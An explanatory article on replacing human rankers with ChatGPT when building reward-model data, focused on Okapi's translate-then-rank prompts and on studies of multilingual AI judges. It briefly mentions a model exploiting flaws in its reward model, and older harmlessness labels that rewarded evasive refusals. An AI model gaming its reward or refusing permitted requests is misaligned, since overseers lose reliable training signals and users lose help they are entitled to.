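# Using ChatGPT Instead of People to Rank Responses for Reward Models

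## Human rankings, reward models and the step ChatGPT takes over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers the model has written, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model then trains to score higher. Comparing answers takes a great deal of paid human time, and since late 2022 researchers have used language models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, for some or all of it, while keeping the rest of the method much the same. In 2023 one project, Okapi, did this in 26 languages.

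### The stages of RLHF

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. A model that has just finished this phase may not answer an instruction such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty", because it only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a large model at this point in its training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009.

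Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer instructions. People write good answers to the salt question and thousands of other instructions, and the model trains to imitate them. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

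Training a model to imitate example answers has limits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. They add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

So the next stage uses comparisons. The fine-tuned model answers the salt question several times, and because its output varies from one attempt to the next, the answers differ. Suppose it produces these four candidate responses (the usual name for several answers to one instruction that someone is going to compare):

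- A explains that rivers wash a little salt out of the rocks and carry it to the sea, where the water evaporates and the salt stays behind.
- B gives the same explanation in the language of a chemistry textbook, with sodium and chloride ions.
- C is cheerful, easy to read and false: the salt comes from fish.
- D restates the question and stops.

A person then ranks the responses from best to worst, say A, B, C, D. This is the only ranking step in training, and the one ChatGPT takes over.

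A ranking is an ordering of three or more responses. It can be split into preference labels, each of which records that one response beat another for a given instruction. The ranking above gives six labels: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The reward model trains on these labels. It is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, so it takes an instruction and a response and returns a score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above the score of the other.

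Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model answers a new instruction, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the model for drifting far from its fine-tuned version, because a model trained only to raise its score can end up exploiting flaws in the reward model. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The person who ranked A to D never sees these later answers and influences them only through the reward model's scores.

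Developers can repeat this process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's responses and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues, however, took most of their comparison data from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

### How people ranked for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked sample outputs, and the researchers checked how often these choices matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for. OpenAI asked this last question because it wanted a team with broad coverage but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. Nineteen of the labellers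 later answered an anonymous survey. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American; about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

A labeller read an instruction and judged the outputs for it one at a time, giving each an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The labeller then ranked all the outputs together by placing them in numbered slots from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs before training.

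OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each instruction, which was a faster way to collect preference labels. Ranking four outputs yields up to six labels, and ranking nine yields up to 36. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts and got roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

The written guidelines changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations of the models. The guidelines that Ouyang and colleagues published come from the final evaluations, so they differ somewhat from those used to label data for InstructGPT's reward model, but they give a good idea of what the work involved. Under these guidelines, a helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, in clear language and without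 rambling. A truthful output does not invent details, and it corrects false premises. When the criteria conflict, the labeller should favour the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, the labeller should choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant who is trying to help.

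This matters for pairs like responses B and C from the salt example. B is correct but too hard for a child to follow, while C suits a child but gives a made-up cause. The printed guidelines favour B, since making up a cause is more than a slight lapse in truthfulness. The choice is less clear under the training priorities. One labeller might think a false explanation helps nobody, while another might think an explanation the child cannot follow is even less helpful. Labellers could raise such edge cases in a shared chat room, where the researchers answered. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as alignment to the preferences of their labellers and themselves, not to human values in general.

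These people often disagreed. The agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same response, was 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group hired without the screening test. To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor. A typical human preference label is therefore one person's opinion, and a colleague would have disagreed with it more than a quarter of the time. It makes little sense to expect an AI ranker (a language model that compares or ranks responses) to agree with people every time.

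At least 96% of the data was in English. The labellers normally skipped anything they lacked the expertise to judge, but they sometimes used a translation service to judge a simple instruction in a language they did not speak. This is a small precedent for Okapi's procedure, in which ChatGPT translates four responses into English and ranks the translations.

### Grading, labelling and rewarding

Language models now judge other models' answers for several purposes, which are easy to confuse because the prompts can look nearly identical. Lambert covers the following uses.

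One use of AI feedback is grading a finished system. A developer asks GPT-4 which of two chatbots better explained why the sea is salty, repeats this kind of comparison over many instructions, and reports in a table how often each chatbot won. Lambert considers this kind of evaluation by far the most common use of AI feedback, because many more people evaluate models than train them.

The judge can also label training data by ranking responses A, B, C and D before the reward model exists. The developer stores the ranking, trains a reward model on it and then no longer needs the judge.

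A judge can also supply rewards directly during reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the score serves as the reward. Developers who do this often give the judge a rubric, a checklist written for each instruction ("names evaporation", "uses words a ten-year-old knows"). Lambert dates the growth of this practice to late 2024 and 2025.

The effect of a judge's mistake depends on how the judgment is used. When a judge grades a finished system wrongly, it misinforms whoever reads the results. When it gives a wrong preference label, the reward model generalises from that label and may repeat the mistake on answers the judge never saw. When its scores serve directly as rewards, the mistake affects the language model immediately. Okapi used ChatGPT as a judge only for labelling, and graded its finished models on multiple-choice tests, which have fixed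 correct answers.

### From harmlessness labels to whole rankings

Anthropic began using AI preference labels for this kind of training in December 2022, for harmlessness only. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for which of two responses was more helpful, but used a language model to judge which was less harmful. The assistant in training wrote two responses to a prompt designed to draw out bad behaviour. A separate model then received the conversation, both responses as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, picked at random, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The label was the probability this model gave to each option, so it also recorded how close the choice was. Bai and colleagues made 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and mixed them with 135,296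 human helpfulness comparisons. They note that the remaining steps are exactly the same as in RLHF.

They called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The name now covers any version of RLHF in which a language model makes the preference labels, with or without a list of principles. According to Lambert, the paper's title caused some early confusion between AI feedback and constitutional AI, which is one example of it.

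Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, which encouraged others to go further. The comparison was not entirely even, as Bai and colleagues partly acknowledge. The people who produced the older human labels chose the less harmful response, so they probably rewarded many evasive refusals. The crowdworkers who tested the finished models were told to prefer a response that engaged with the request and included an explanation when both were equally harmless. Some of the AI labels' advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better judge. Still, the experiment showed that a model's labels can replace a person's in the pipeline and produce a usable assistant.

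Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness, too, could be trained without human feedback, but left that for later work. In April 2023, *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft Research, described training data that GPT-4 had generated. Most of it was example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but the release also included comparison data for training reward models. To produce the comparisons, GPT-4 rated responses from three models, including itself, on their general quality, as InstructGPT's contractors had done.

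*Okapi* (Lai et al., 2023) provides instructions and ranked responses in 26 languages, including several, such as Kannada and Nepali, for which hardly any such data existed. Each language has 52,000 instructions with answers for supervised fine-tuning, 42,000 ranked examples for the reward model and 64,000 instructions for reinforcement learning. By comparison, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 ranked prompts. Across all 26 languages, Okapi has about 1.1 million rankings. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent. At those prices, ranking Okapi's responses would have cost more than a million dollars with people and less than about $11,000 with a model. The figure for people excludes the cost of finding and screening labellers who read languages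 such as Telugu.

Lai and colleagues call Okapi the "first system with instruction-tuned LLMs based on RLHF for multiple languages", but no person ranked any of its responses. Okapi is RLAIF in the terminology that Bai and colleagues introduced, and readers who take the H literally will wrongly assume that people ranked the responses used to train its reward models. People wrote about 200 seed instructions, from which a model generated the rest, and ChatGPT itself was trained with human feedback. But that feedback was on other answers, written by OpenAI's models, and nobody checked whether speakers of the 26 languages would have ranked Okapi's responses in the same order as ChatGPT did. The distinction still matters because researchers still use the data. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) trains reward models on 16,000 of Okapi's ranked examples from each of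 several languages and describes the data as "preference comparisons".

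## The prompt that translates four responses and then ranks them

The Okapi team, from the University of Oregon and Adobe Research, got its rankings by repeating a two-part exchange with ChatGPT about 1.09 million times. The team first sent an instruction and four candidate responses, all in the target language (the language the finished model is meant to answer in), and asked for an English translation. It then asked ChatGPT to rank the translated responses. This translate-then-rank procedure uses two short prompts, and most of their clauses deal with a practical problem.

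### Where the instructions and responses came from

The instructions were first written in English. The first 52,000, with their answers, came from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset. An OpenAI model generated them, using samples from 175 human-written instructions as examples. *Okapi* added 30 seed instructions, including logic questions and requests to find the events in a text, and used the same method to generate another 106,000. It kept a new instruction only if the wording differed enough from all the earlier ones. ChatGPT then translated all 158,000 instructions and their answers into each of the 26 languages.

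To get responses to rank, the team fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BLOOM and LLaMA, on the translated Alpaca data, one language at a time. Each model has about seven billion parameters. BLOOM covers all 26 languages and LLaMA covers 14 of them. For each language, the team drew 42,000 instructions from the 106,000 new ones and collected four responses to each from a fine-tuned model. None of these instructions came from the Alpaca data, so the model had not trained on answers to them.

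The responses come from the same model that reinforcement learning later improves. This helps the reward model learn to compare the sort of answers that model gives, including its typical mistakes. But all four responses may be bad, so a rank of 1 means only that ChatGPT preferred a response to the other three. Getting four bad responses is a real risk in a language like Kannada, which makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, compared with 46% for English.

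Each instruction also had a translated reference answer from the generation step. The team did not include it in the ranking prompts, so ChatGPT had to work out what a correct answer would be.

### Turn one: translation

In the first message, the team tells ChatGPT to expect an instruction, an input and "four possible responses", and asks it to translate them all into English. The input is the text the instruction applies to, such as a paragraph to summarise. Many instructions have no input, in which case a marker meaning "empty" takes its place. The responses follow, numbered 1 to 4. The answers in Okapi's translated data average about 83 word fragments, so four of that length fit easily into one message.

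The team chose English because ChatGPT performed better in it, and several team members had measured the difference. In *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on seven kinds of language task in March and early April 2023. One task was to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. With the task description in English, ChatGPT was right for 70.2% of English pairs, 64.8% of French, 48.8% of Hindi and 43.7% of Urdu. Translating the task description into the language of the sentences lowered average accuracy over 15 languages from 57.0% to 37.3%, and accuracy in Hindi to 5.6%. Guessing among three options would give about 33%, so many of the Hindi replies were probably not usable answers.

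These results are a good reason to write the prompts in English. They also suggest that ChatGPT judges English text more reliably, although it labelled parts of speech, for example, more accurately in French and Spanish. Lai and colleagues found the English advantage mainly in tasks that need more reasoning, and ranking four answers is closer to those. But they did not test ranking, or compare translated text with the original, so we can't tell from their study whether translation improves a ranking. *Okapi* argues for translation partly on grounds of convenience, because if ChatGPT ranks in English, the difficulties of working in 26 languages are confined to the translation step.

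The translation prompt for ranking lacks three requirements that were in the prompt the team used to translate its instructions. That earlier prompt required ChatGPT to leave programming code alone, use exact terminology and produce text that native speakers would find natural. The ranking prompt also has no warning against correcting a response, so ChatGPT may turn a clumsy Nepali sentence into a smooth English one before judging how natural it is.

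Translating the instruction as well can help, even though the team already had the English original, because the model answered the Nepali translation. If that translation had changed the meaning, translating it back would show ChatGPT something close to the question the model received.

### Turn two: ranking

The second message has ChatGPT rank the translated responses by "correctness with respect to the instruction and input, coherence, and naturalness". ChatGPT combines these factors into one overall rank for each response, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

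The prompt does not define the three factors or specify their relative weight, so ChatGPT has to decide whether a correct but awkward answer beats a fluent one with a small error. OpenAI's contractors were given written guidelines for such conflicts and a chat room where they could ask about anything the guidelines didn't settle. Those guidelines covered harmlessness, which Okapi's list omits. Nothing in the prompt's wording favours a refusal over accurate, well-written instructions for something dangerous, though ChatGPT's own training might lead it to prefer the refusal.

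Okapi's prompt forbids ties, which OpenAI's project allowed. Each ranking of four responses therefore gives exactly six preference labels, which keeps the data uniform. But ChatGPT must rank one response above another even when neither is better. Four answers from one model can be nearly identical, and if two of them differ only by a comma, the reward model still trains on an arbitrary label.

The rest of the prompt specifies the output format. ChatGPT must write one line for each of the four responses, giving its number and rank, in the original order and without explanation. This fixed format is easy for a program to read, which matters because there are more than a million replies to process.

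The team gives two reasons for splitting the work into two turns. First, a single reply containing both the translations and the ranks would be long, and its layout would vary. With two turns, the second reply contains only the ranks. Second, ChatGPT reads the whole conversation before it replies, so it can refer to its own translations when it ranks. It still has the original text, but the ranking prompt refers only to the translations.

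A possible drawback of the strict format is that the model must rank Response 1 before it has written anything about the other three responses. A language model writes its reply from left to right, and the format puts that rank first.

Devine (2024) later made different choices on almost all of these points. In *Are You Sure?*, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. It read the responses in their original language and wrote short notes on the merits and drawbacks of each before ranking them, with ties allowed. Devine also told GPT-4 to consider whether each response was fluent in the language the user would expect, because a common failure is to answer correctly but in English when the question is in another language. Okapi's prompts don't include this instruction, and translation makes the failure harder to notice because every response is in English by the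 second turn.

### A worked example in Indonesian

Suppose the instruction is the earlier question about the sea, this time in Indonesian, one of Okapi's 26 languages: "Jelaskan kepada anak berusia sepuluh tahun mengapa air laut asin" ("Explain to a ten-year-old why sea water is salty"). It has no accompanying input. The fine-tuned model produces four responses, and the team numbers them and sends them to ChatGPT. The table gives each response, its translation from turn one and its rank from turn two. The text is invented, but the ranks come from the sample output printed in *Okapi*.

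| Place in the prompt | Response in Indonesian | Translation (turn one) | Rank (turn two) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1 | Air laut asin karena ikan mengeluarkan garam saat berenang! | Sea water is salty because fish release salt when they swim! | 3 |
| Response 2 | Sungai membawa sedikit garam dari batuan ke laut. Air laut menguap, tetapi garamnya tertinggal. | Rivers carry a little salt from rocks to the sea. The sea water evaporates, but the salt stays behind. | 1 |
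| Response 3 | Pertanyaannya adalah mengapa air laut asin. | The question is why sea water is salty. | 4 |
| Response 4 | Ion natrium dan klorida hasil pelapukan batuan terakumulasi di laut karena evaporasi. | Sodium and chloride ions from the weathering of rocks accumulate in the sea because of evaporation. | 2 |

ChatGPT's second reply has four lines, and the ranks in them read 3, 1, 4, 2.

The numbers are ranks, listed in the order in which the responses appeared. Response 1 came third, Response 2 first, Response 3 fourth and Response 4 second, so the order from best to worst is Response 2, Response 4, Response 1, Response 3. Someone could easily mistake "3, 1, 4, 2" for the order itself, which in this case would exactly reverse the ranking, putting Response 3 first and Response 2 last. The reward model would then learn to prefer an answer that restates the question to one that explains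 the salt.

Read correctly, the reply gives six preference labels:

- Response 2 over Response 4
- Response 2 over Response 1
- Response 2 over Response 3
- Response 4 over Response 1
- Response 4 over Response 3
- Response 1 over Response 3

Most of these comparisons are easy. Response 2 does well on all three factors, while Response 3 is coherent and natural but does not answer the question. The hard comparison, as for a human labeller, is between the textbook answer (Response 4) and the cheerful but false one (Response 1). ChatGPT ranked the true answer higher. If it had counted suitability for a ten-year-old as part of "correctness with respect to the instruction", the ranking might have been 2, 1, 4, 3, which would have changed only one of the six pairwise labels.

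### A million rankings

The exact total is 1,092,000 ranked sets, which contain about 4.37 million responses. Each set required two replies from ChatGPT, or about 2.18 million in all. At six pairs per set, the rankings imply 6,552,000 preference labels, or 252,000 per language.

The number of ranked sets is a better guide than the number of pairs to how many separate judgments the dataset contains. All six labels from a set of four responses depend on one reply from ChatGPT, and each response appears in three of them. If ChatGPT mistranslates a good response and ranks it last, three labels are wrong.

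Researchers who use the data do not always count it this way. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* puts Okapi at "over 40k preference pairs per language", or about one pair per instruction. Its conclusion even refers to "human preference data".

The team released the rankings for non-commercial research. The project's code repository, *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), offers one set of rankings per language. Neither the repository's description nor the paper makes clear whether the released responses came from BLOOM, LLaMA or both. The source matters to anyone training another model on this data, because a reward model learns most about the kind of answer it was trained on.

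### What the paper leaves out

*Okapi* does not name the version of ChatGPT that did the ranking. It was probably a GPT-3.5 model, since the paper mentions GPT-4 separately and Lai and colleagues had described ChatGPT that spring as built on the GPT-3.5 series. But OpenAI has offered several models under the ChatGPT name, so without the version nobody can repeat the rankings or test the same ranker for a particular weakness. Devine, by comparison, gives the exact release of GPT-4 and the randomness setting.

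Okapi also does not mention shuffling the responses before ranking them. Language models can show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In Devine's experiment, GPT-4 ranked every set of seven responses five times, and Devine changed only the order of the responses and the order in which GPT-4 was to discuss them. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses came top all five times, and only 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones came last all five times. Devine's responses came from strong models and were often close in quality, so the figures do not carry over directly to Okapi, but they show that a single ranking can depend heavily on the order of the responses.

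Shuffling was probably less important for Okapi than for Devine. If a project always lists the answers from seven different models in the same order, a ranker that favours the first answer will favour one of the models, and the reward model may learn to score that model's style higher. Okapi's four responses to an instruction seem to come from one model. If the team sampled them independently, no kind of answer was more likely to come first, and position bias would add random errors to the labels without favouring any style. But some generation methods list the most likely answer first, and the paper does not describe how the team generated its four.

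Part of the missing comparison with human rankings would have been fairly easy. Anyone who reads English could have ranked a sample of the translated sets to test the second turn, in which ChatGPT ranks the responses. Checking the translations from the first turn requires people who read English and either Telugu or Nepali.

Okapi also does not report the accuracy of its reward models, meaning how often they give the higher score to the response ChatGPT preferred, on sets kept out of training. Low accuracy would have suggested that ChatGPT's rankings were inconsistent or that the reward model had failed to learn them. Even high accuracy would have shown only that the rankings followed some pattern, not that speakers of the language would agree with them. *Meta-Learning Preferences* measures this kind of accuracy in languages including Slovak and Indonesian, but for its own reward models,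 after adapting them with 100 examples. The only evidence about Okapi's reward models is indirect and comes from the benchmark scores of the language models trained against them.

The Okapi paper also doesn't report how many replies broke the required format. Devine discarded 48 of 2,762 prompts, just under 2%, because a ranking failed or could not be read. A similar rate in Okapi would have affected about 19,000 of its more than a million sets.

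In its limitations section, *Okapi* acknowledges relying on ChatGPT for rankings as well as translations. It warns that "the generated and translated data might involve unexpected noise" and may not perfectly reflect what people would have written in each language. The shorter version, published at a conference in December 2023, instead has an ethical statement, which warns that the finished models may inherit made-up facts, biases and toxic content from ChatGPT and the other models involved.

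Neither version estimates how much noise there is or separates random errors from consistent ones. A reward model may still learn the right pattern from 42,000 rankings if ChatGPT sometimes swaps two similar responses at random. But if ChatGPT always misreads the same Tamil construction, more rankings from the same prompt will repeat the mistake. As a remedy, the limitations section proposes that future work use instructions and test questions from people, but it does not propose human rankings.

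## What translating into English gains and loses

A translation mistake that repeats across thousands of rankings is worth accepting only if the ranker gains more by working in English. The case for translate-then-rank therefore depends on three claims:

- The ranker judges better in English than in the target language.
- The English translations keep the differences between responses that should decide the ranking.
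- Translating adds fewer wrong labels than it prevents.

The Okapi team did not test any of these on rankings. The obvious experiment is to have one ranker order both the original responses and their translations, then ask speakers of the original language which order is better. The closest published studies each leave out part of this design.

### Judging in English

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested four models on all 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark in which each item has an instruction and two responses, one objectively better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the items into Chinese and rewrote them in a mixture of Chinese and English. The four models then picked the better response in each version, seeing every pair in both orders. All four were most accurate in English. The table counts a tie as half right.

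| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that differed between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

In the mixed version, between 10.7% and 12.9% of verdicts differed from the English ones. Many of the changes cancelled out. Yin's figures for GPT-4.1 Mini imply that about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and about 4% from wrong to right. Some of the changes are ordinary instability, since swapping the order of the two responses in English changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 9.3% of DeepSeek's.

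The judges showed no general bias toward English. Yin also had them compare a correct English answer with its Chinese translation, which should be a tie. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and in the rest they chose the Chinese version more often.

This result gives little support to Okapi's method of translating responses into English, because Yin's judges did best on text that hadn't been translated. LLMBar's items were originally written in English, so Yin's Chinese versions are all translations, and the judges may have done worse because the text was Chinese or because it was translated. In Okapi, the Telugu response is the original and the English is the translation.

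Yin instructed GPT-4.1 Mini to preserve every factual, mathematical and formatting error when translating, because fixing the weaker answer would make the benchmark's label wrong. An automatic check, which could not detect changes in meaning, then flagged 19 items for possible problems such as missing numbers. Without those items, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested far more languages, 25 in all. They gave five models the same correct answers in up to 20 languages at a time and had the models accept or reject each answer, or grade it from 1 to 5. They treated each language as a rater and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. The average kappa was about 0.3. Neither larger models nor models trained specially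 for many languages were reliably more consistent.

A low kappa can make disagreement between languages sound worse than it is when a judge accepts nearly every answer. GPT-3.5, probably the closest of the five judges to Okapi's ranker, accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading-comprehension task, with a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means they actually matched about 96% of the time. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) describe the same effect in their own data in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. GPT-3.5's results on maths are more worrying, because it accepted 74.5% of the correct solutions with a kappa of 0.19. That works out at 69% agreement, so in nearly a third of comparisons it gave the same solution different verdicts in two languages.

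Fu and Liu tested single answers because matching sets of wrong answers in many languages are hard to get. A ranker can be inconsistent at grading single answers and still rank well. If it scores every Nepali answer half a point too high, the order of four Nepali answers stays the same. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports roughly this pattern. Scores for single answers shifted considerably with the language, while each judge's accuracy at picking the better of two responses varied by only about five percentage points. Yin's drops of three to six points are about the same size.

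The gap can be much larger in languages with little training text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested GPT-4o on MM-Eval, an 18-language benchmark for judges. It was right on 78.5% of the English items, 62.1% of the Bengali and 58.2% of the Telugu. On a second benchmark, in 23 mostly better-resourced languages, it averaged 85.8%, compared with 86.0% on the English counterpart. Items may be harder in one language than in another, so these gaps are only approximate. Still, there is good reason to have the ranker work in English for Telugu responses, and very little for Spanish ones.

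### What the English version leaves out

Translation usually preserves the facts, so the English version is adequate for judging correctness and, mostly, coherence. In the Indonesian example, the claim that fish release salt remains false in English, and a response that only repeats the question still does so.

Naturalness, the third factor in Okapi's ranking prompt, is harder to judge after translation. ChatGPT writes all four translations, so they tend to come out in ChatGPT's English. If it then ranks them by how natural they sound, it is mostly comparing samples of its own prose. The remaining differences can even favor the less natural response, because a stiff Tamil sentence that follows English word order translates smoothly into English, while an idiomatic one may need awkward English to convey it.

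The reward model has to score text in the target language. If a label depends on something that exists only in the English version, the reward model may learn to link that label to a feature of the original that had nothing to do with it.

Suppose two German responses differ only in that one has "Das Salz bleibt im Meer" and the other has "Der Salz bleibt im Meer", which uses the wrong article and would bother a German reader. Both translate as "The salt stays in the sea". An instruction like Yin's to preserve errors would not help much, since English has only one word for "the". Because Okapi's prompt forbids ties, there is roughly an even chance that the reward model will be trained to prefer the incorrect German.

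Translation can also erase differences in politeness. A French user asks for a message to a bank, and one response begins "Pouvez-vous m'envoyer le contrat ?" while another begins "Peux-tu m'envoyer le contrat ?" The second addresses the bank clerk like a friend or a child, but both translate as "Can you send me the contract?" A careful translator could note the level of formality, but Okapi's prompt has no instruction to do so.

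Jokes are even harder to translate. "¿Qué hace una abeja en el gimnasio? Zumba" asks what a bee does at the gym, and the answer means both "it buzzes" and Zumba, the dance workout. The translator has to pick one meaning, which loses the joke. A ranker reading "What does a bee do at the gym? It buzzes" would reasonably put it below a joke that works in English, even if that joke isn't funny in Spanish.

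Translating a question about local facts into English may remove the context needed to judge the answer. Suppose someone asks in Danish which number to call for an ambulance. The right answer is almost certainly 112, because nearly everyone who asks in Danish is in Denmark. Once the question is in English, nothing in it points to Denmark, so a response that gives the American number, 911, looks good.

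Translation also hides the fact that a response is in the wrong language. If a model answers a Hindi question in English, its answer may look better than the others because it has not been through a translator. Reading the originals would not guarantee a better label. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, they mostly preferred the English answer. When the question was in the other language, the result depended on the model, and Aya Expanse 32B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, almost always preferred English. A judge with that preference would reward the wrong-language answer even when given the originals, whereas Okapi's procedure rewards it because translation hides the language. A better fix is to detect the language of each response with a simple program before ranking.

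How often such cases arise depends on the responses. When one is true and another is nonsense, a lost article or a missing "vous" hardly matters. Okapi's models were small and were trained on very little Kannada or Telugu, so they probably produced many responses that differed obviously in content. They probably also made many grammatical mistakes, which translation is most likely to correct.

### Translating first compared with reading the original

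Mehrabi and colleagues come closest to testing Okapi's method. They tested nine kinds of prompt on four open models in 27 languages. One prompt, called Trans-Eval, tells the judge to "mentally translate" the text into English, write down its understanding in English and use that to score the text. The judge can still see the original, as it can in Okapi's conversation. Another prompt gives the same kind of English instructions but has the judge assess the original text directly.

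They compared the scores with human scores for machine translations into 11 African languages, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Averaged over the four judges, the correlation was 0.27 for translating first and 0.37 for reading the original, and translating first was worse for every judge. The best prompt, which also told the judge to act as a professional translator, reached 0.40. The paper's headline figures are 0.321 for translating first and 0.483 for the best prompt, but these averages include two datasets of English text, where there was nothing to translate.

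This is evidence against translating into English first, but it comes from a task that suits the method badly. Mehrabi and colleagues used Trans-Eval only for translation and summarisation, and they had human scores outside English only for translation. A Swahili translation is good partly because it reads well in Swahili, which is hard to judge from an English paraphrase. The quality of an answer about sea salt depends more on its content. The judges also scored texts one at a time instead of ranking them, and none of the 11 languages is among Okapi's 26.

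When the judge translated first, its average scores varied less between languages than under any other prompt except one that makes it reason step by step. This is an apparent advantage, but scores can also be stable because the judge is missing differences in quality. Most of the translation datasets contained only good human translations, and one contained real machine output of mixed quality in African languages. Adding that dataset lowered the average score for low-resource languages by 0.46 to 0.52 points out of 5 under the six other prompts for this task, but by only 0.32 under Trans-Eval. The smaller drop would be expected if the judge were repairing bad text as it translated, though Mehrabi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

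A study of human rights is more favourable to translation. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked language models in eight languages about governments restricting people's rights, for example by detaining suspects without charge. They translated the non-English answers into English and had a judge rate each from strongly rejecting the restriction to strongly endorsing it. To see whether translation affected the results, they had Gemma 3 27B judge the answers both in English and in the original language. The scores were close for the better-resourced languages, but for Zulu, judging in English moved the average towards endorsement and produced more extreme scores.

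Samway and colleagues suspect that the translation from Zulu lost information. That is plausible, since Zulu also did worst when they translated their scenarios out of English and back. Spanish averaged 0.955, Hindi 0.938 and Zulu 0.812 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. But no Zulu speaker judged the answers, so the experiment shows that the two methods disagree without showing which is wrong. Gemma may instead have misread the Zulu, in which case the English scores were better. The experiment also measured only whether an answer approved of something, which translation preserves more easily than style. And a good average can include bad failures. Russian averaged 0.922, but one scenario scored 0.144.

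Judging responses in their original language has its own bias. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose between a text and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. Such translations often have a recognisable style, known as translationese. The researchers kept the two versions within 5% of each other in length, showed each pair in both orders and counted only verdicts that stayed the same. GPT-4o showed some preference for the translated version across the range of languages, most strongly in those with little training text.

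In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues also inserted a mistake into the machine version, which should have made the choice easy. On one set of open-ended questions, their base model, an open Qwen3 model, still chose the flawed text in 9% of consistent verdicts for high-resource languages, 34% for Zulu and 47% for Yoruba. The rates were much lower than for Zulu and Yoruba in the languages the study shares with Okapi: 8% for Bengali, 9% for Hindi, 11% for Nepali, 14% for Telugu and 16% for Tamil. The judges tended to favour text whose internal representation in the model was closer to English, and text that was easier to predict from an English translation.

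I doubt that translating before ranking does much to reduce this preference. A ranker that reads English can't be swayed by the style of the Telugu, but Telugu that closely follows English should also translate into smoother English. Okapi's models could easily have picked up that style, because they learned to answer from text that ChatGPT had translated out of English. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether translating first weakens or strengthens the preference.

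### Checking with people who speak the language

Speakers of the language could settle most of these questions, but researchers consult them least where they would be most useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use language models to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the model's judgments with people's judgments or with trusted labels in at least one of the languages, two checked only whether the model was consistent with itself, and eight did not check the model's judgments at all.

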